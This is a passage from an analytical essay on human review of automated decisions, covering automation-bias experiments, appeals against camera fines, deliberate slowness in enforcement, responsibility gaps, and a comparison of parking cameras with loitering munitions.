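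Some evidence suggests that better machines make people check less. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better machine can still be safer overall. Suppose an improved system makes 10 wrong proposals in 1,000 instead of 100, and its reviewers, now complacent, catch only 20 per cent of them instead of 60. If they review every proposal, 8 wrong actions get through instead of 40. But most of the protection now comes from the software, so the agency shouldn't describe the reviewer as a strong safeguard.

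Legislators make a similar mistake when they treat a person as a part they can add or remove. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) applies Bainbridge's argument to five legal responses to automation, including rules on railway safety and automated phone calls. Lawmakers and judges tried to protect some value by putting a person into the loop or taking one out. Jones argues that this left the value less protected than before, because the rules ignored how people and machines depend on each other.

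### Testing people with bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

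People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 25 per cent chance of switching after advice from an AI, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

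Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training. This difference barely affected the young civilians.

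The researchers think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. The estimates adjust for this and for age, sex and knowledge of AI, but other differences may remain, and the civilians took the test three years earlier. It is still encouraging that a group of future officers usually resisted wrong advice when they could check it.

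The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust, is probably misleading. The cadets' analysis covers 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept a right answer that the AI had agreed with. The researchers caution that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

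People deferred much more in an experiment that gave them nothing to check the advice against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to say from memory whether it contained enemies or civilians, hear a humanlike robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot, which agreed or disagreed at random, warned them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

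When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and reversed the decision to kill or spare in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Those who gave in were no more confident in their new answer than in their old one. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

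These participants had no way of knowing that the advice was random, so they were not foolish to follow it. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes had been independent of theirs, siding with it in a disagreement would have been correct almost four times in five. A reviewer with no more information than a fairly accurate machine should usually defer to it, but then the review adds nothing.

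Working with a machine for longer doesn't necessarily make people harder to sway. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then faced a hypothetical dilemma with five options, from saving all the soldiers to saving all the civilians. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the assistant then advised them to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original choice.

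Of the cadets advised by the robot, 49 per cent changed their minds, compared with 48 per cent of those advised by the human, so the problem isn't specific to machines. Because every cadet got advice, we can't tell whether some changed their minds simply because the researchers asked them again. The result is a reason to show a decision-maker the arguments for different options together, since the order of two recommendations may otherwise affect who lives.

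### What a simulation leaves out

None of these four studies tested police officers or experienced military commanders. The participants knew that nobody would die, had no superior pressing them for more targets, and judged at most about a dozen cases. An officer might be more careful when lives are at stake, or less careful by the three-hundredth proposal of a shift. The aircraft tests measured only whether people followed a wrong recommendation, and Kahn and colleagues point out that they could not measure how often people miss a danger because the machine raised no alert.

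Real cases don't settle the matter either, partly because researchers disagree about what happened in them. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers spent only seconds on each of Lavender's names were probably wrong. They also say the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner, while Jones says the crew failed to question an incorrect one. The official inquiry supports neither account, since Aegis had not identified the type of aircraft.

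Hartzog and colleagues describe a more hopeful case, quoting a 2013 report on Steve Silva, a policeman in Modesto, California, who had to approve every ticket from the city's red-light cameras. He received about 40 cases each morning, spent a few hours on them and rejected about 20 per cent. He had clear photographs, several minutes for each case and a simple rule that any doubt favoured the driver, whereas Patriot operators had seconds and a symbol on a screen. But his rejection rate doesn't show how many wrong tickets he approved.

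An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by slipping in test cases whose right answer it knows. Airports already do this with security staff, whose X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag. A city could add photographs of cars that stopped legally and count how many its officials approve for a fine, and an air force could add schools and hospitals to a list of proposed targets in an exercise. The software would have to block the test cases from going any further. These tests would measure the reviewers' catch rate at their real workload, which no laboratory study can do.

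### Appeals after a fine, checks before a strike

A city can cancel a wrong fine and return the money, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. Hartzog and colleagues describe traffic camera failures as annoying to innocent people but not catastrophic. They suggest that people should handle the appeals if enforcement is automatic. The city can then accept more initial mistakes because a person will correct some of them on appeal.

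An appeal helps only those who make one. If 20 of the 70 people wrongly fined in the example appealed and won, the other 50 would still have paid. The city can make appeals easier by enclosing the photographs with the fine, accepting appeals online and suspending the fine until someone has decided the case. Because a faulty camera repeats its mistakes, one successful appeal should also lead to refunds for every other driver the camera wrongly fined.

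Many harms are harder to reverse than a fine but less final than a death. Australia could refund the money it took under Robodebt, but it could not undo years of distress. Police who stop the wrong car at gunpoint can apologise and let the driver go if no one has fired. Designers should therefore consider an action's worst likely outcome and how long a correction would take, since a refund after three years is little help to someone who needed the money for rent.

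Checks on a lethal strike have to happen before it. A later inquiry may lead to compensation for a family or help prevent the next mistake, but the person who could have explained the misunderstanding is dead, and the attacker usually holds most of the evidence. Before the strike, the attacker can compare the target with recent images, require approval from someone with independent information and keep the ability to call the weapon off until shortly before impact. Sometimes it can instead choose an action that is easier to reverse, such as sending a coast guard crew to board a boat, since the crew can let the boat go if it is the wrong one.

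Missile defence is the hardest case for this principle, because failing to act can also be irreversible. If an officer must approve each launch and responds too slowly, the ship's crew may die. The most useful checks here are the limits commanders set on automatic mode before an attack. Commanders must also switch the mode off once the threat has passed, because every extra hour increases the risk that the weapon will fire on an airliner.

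### Keeping some of the process slow

Hartzog and colleagues propose that when an agency automates surveillance, analysis or action, it should deliberately keep some human work, and therefore some slowness, at another stage. If surveillance is done by camera, people should review what is flagged. If software is also used to determine guilt, a person should review the decision. If the penalty is automatic too, people should hear the appeals.

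Their reason is that legislators wrote most laws assuming enforcement would be expensive. In the West Point programming experiment, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets for a one-hour commute, on a route with at most two police cars. A slow process limits that total and makes an agency choose which offences matter. It also allows for good excuses, such as having a passenger who needs a hospital.

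Legal requirements can also slow enforcement. American police need authorisation before they tap a phone, which keeps the number of wiretaps far below what the technology would allow. Iowa City's much stricter ordinance let the city use traffic cameras only if an officer was present, saw the offence and issued the ticket in person, which gave up nearly all the savings from automation. Hartzog and colleagues would even leave people some freedom to frustrate surveillance, for example by wearing masks that defeat facial recognition. That is harder to defend as a way of slowing enforcement, because the city can't limit the protection to protesters and deny it to robbers.

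Human review is expensive. At Silva's pace of 40 cases a day, a road that produced 1,100 flags a day would need about 28 officers. Cities also have a financial reason to avoid delay, since Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013. A dangerous driver can also injure people while the case waits for review.

The strongest objection is that human discretion can be biased. Hartzog and colleagues accept this and cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that police authority makes stereotypes especially dangerous. Joh also notes that officers often use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes, which they could not do if cameras replaced traffic stops. The Florida study of speeding fines found bias against minority drivers. A city that kept roadside stops as its slow, human stage would therefore keep one of the old system's worst features.

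An official in an office who can cancel tickets but not add any has less room for bias, but still some. Silva compared each driver's photograph with licence records, so he saw the face of everyone he excused. A city could have one official decide whether the car broke the rule before another identifies the driver. It could also record a reason for each cancellation and publish the cancellation rate for each district.

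With these precautions, the proposal is a sensible guide to where people are needed, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many. Hartzog and colleagues want agencies to preserve inefficiency "proportionally", but there is no common unit for a camera's speed and an official's care. Delay also isn't valuable by itself, because a wrong ticket that sits unread in a queue for two days is just as wrong when it goes out.

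### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't foresee everything a learning machine will do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose or control the particular attack. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for the same problem with learning machines in general.

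The usual reply is that commanders and designers remain answerable for the risks they chose. An officer who sends a weapon to a busy road, knowing that it sometimes mistakes buses for trucks, has chosen to put the people on the buses at risk. The political scientist Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and commanders share responsibility because they set the limits within which the weapon acts.

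This reply is convincing for current loitering munitions, because identifiable people choose the area, the time and the target profile. Sparrow was mainly concerned with more capable machines that would act for reasons of their own. But even a current weapon may kill the wrong person when everyone involved has acted reasonably. Criminal law generally requires intent or at least recklessness, so there may be nobody to convict. The same can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions. Even then, a government can explain what happened, pay compensation and withdraw the weapon.

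Blame often falls on the wrong person instead of disappearing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control may take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Iran's decision to blame the operator who shot down the Ukrainian airliner in 2020 looks like another example.

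An approval button can create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The log will record that a named officer approved a strike, but it may not record that the officer had a few seconds, no recent photograph and hundreds more proposals waiting. Investigators should therefore ask what the officer could realistically have noticed and who decided on those conditions. Elish's argument doesn't excuse operators who ignore a clear warning.

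Responsibility can also be unclear when no autonomous weapon is involved. In the Minab school case, some officers and the software's maker each considered it the other's job to catch outdated records. Naming one person in advance to check the age of every record might have prevented this confusion.

Designers can therefore assign responsibility before the system runs. One named person should answer for the threshold, another for the data and a third for the number of cases each reviewer gets. The reviewer should answer only for what they had the time and information to check. Kahn and colleagues argue that if military procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves, the cause of a mistake is a decision by senior officers, not the bias of the soldier who followed the procedures.

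### A parking camera and a loitering munition

The same decisions lead to very different designs for a parking camera that fines drivers who overstay and a loitering munition that searches a road for military trucks.

| Decision | Parking camera | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody answers | The ticket can go out, or become a warning | The weapon doesn't attack, and ends its flight somewhere safe |
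| What a reviewer needs | Photographs with times, payment records and a few minutes | Clear live video, current information about civilians nearby and enough time to use both |
| How to correct a mistake | Cancel the fine, refund it and look for others like it | Call off the attack before impact; nothing works afterwards |
| Where to keep human work | Appeals, plus regular checks of a sample of tickets | The choice of each target |
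| Who answers | The city, even if a contractor runs the system | The commander who chose the road and the officials who approved the weapon; the operator, for what the video showed |

The camera can reasonably be more autonomous than the weapon. If 1 per cent of its tickets are wrong, then by the earlier formula automatic tickets do more good than harm as long as a wrong ticket does less than 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. That condition is easy to meet if a driver can cancel a wrong ticket in five minutes with a photograph of the receipt, but doubtful if the driver has to take a day off work to attend a hearing.

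The munition fails the same test on a quiet road. In the earlier example with 10 military trucks a day, the software matched 9 of them but also 19 civilian vehicles. Letting the munition attack every match would do more good than harm only if the good of destroying one truck were more than twice the harm of hitting one civilian vehicle. No commander could defend that weighting, and the law of war would not allow it.

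Requiring approval would not by itself make the weapon acceptable there. An operator who looked at every match and caught 60 per cent of the wrong ones would still approve attacks on about 8 civilian vehicles along with the 9 trucks. Even an operator who caught 95 per cent would approve about one attack on a civilian vehicle a day. The commander would have to measure how well operators recognise civilian vehicles on the drone's video, and keep the weapon away from roads where they can't recognise them reliably.

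A designer also has to decide what the drone does when jamming cuts its link to the operator. If the operator has already approved a particular truck, the drone can finish the attack using terminal guidance. If not, it should abandon the attack, and some trucks the army could have destroyed will escape. This will happen most where jamming is heaviest, so commanders there will have the strongest reason to ask for a version that doesn't wait for approval.
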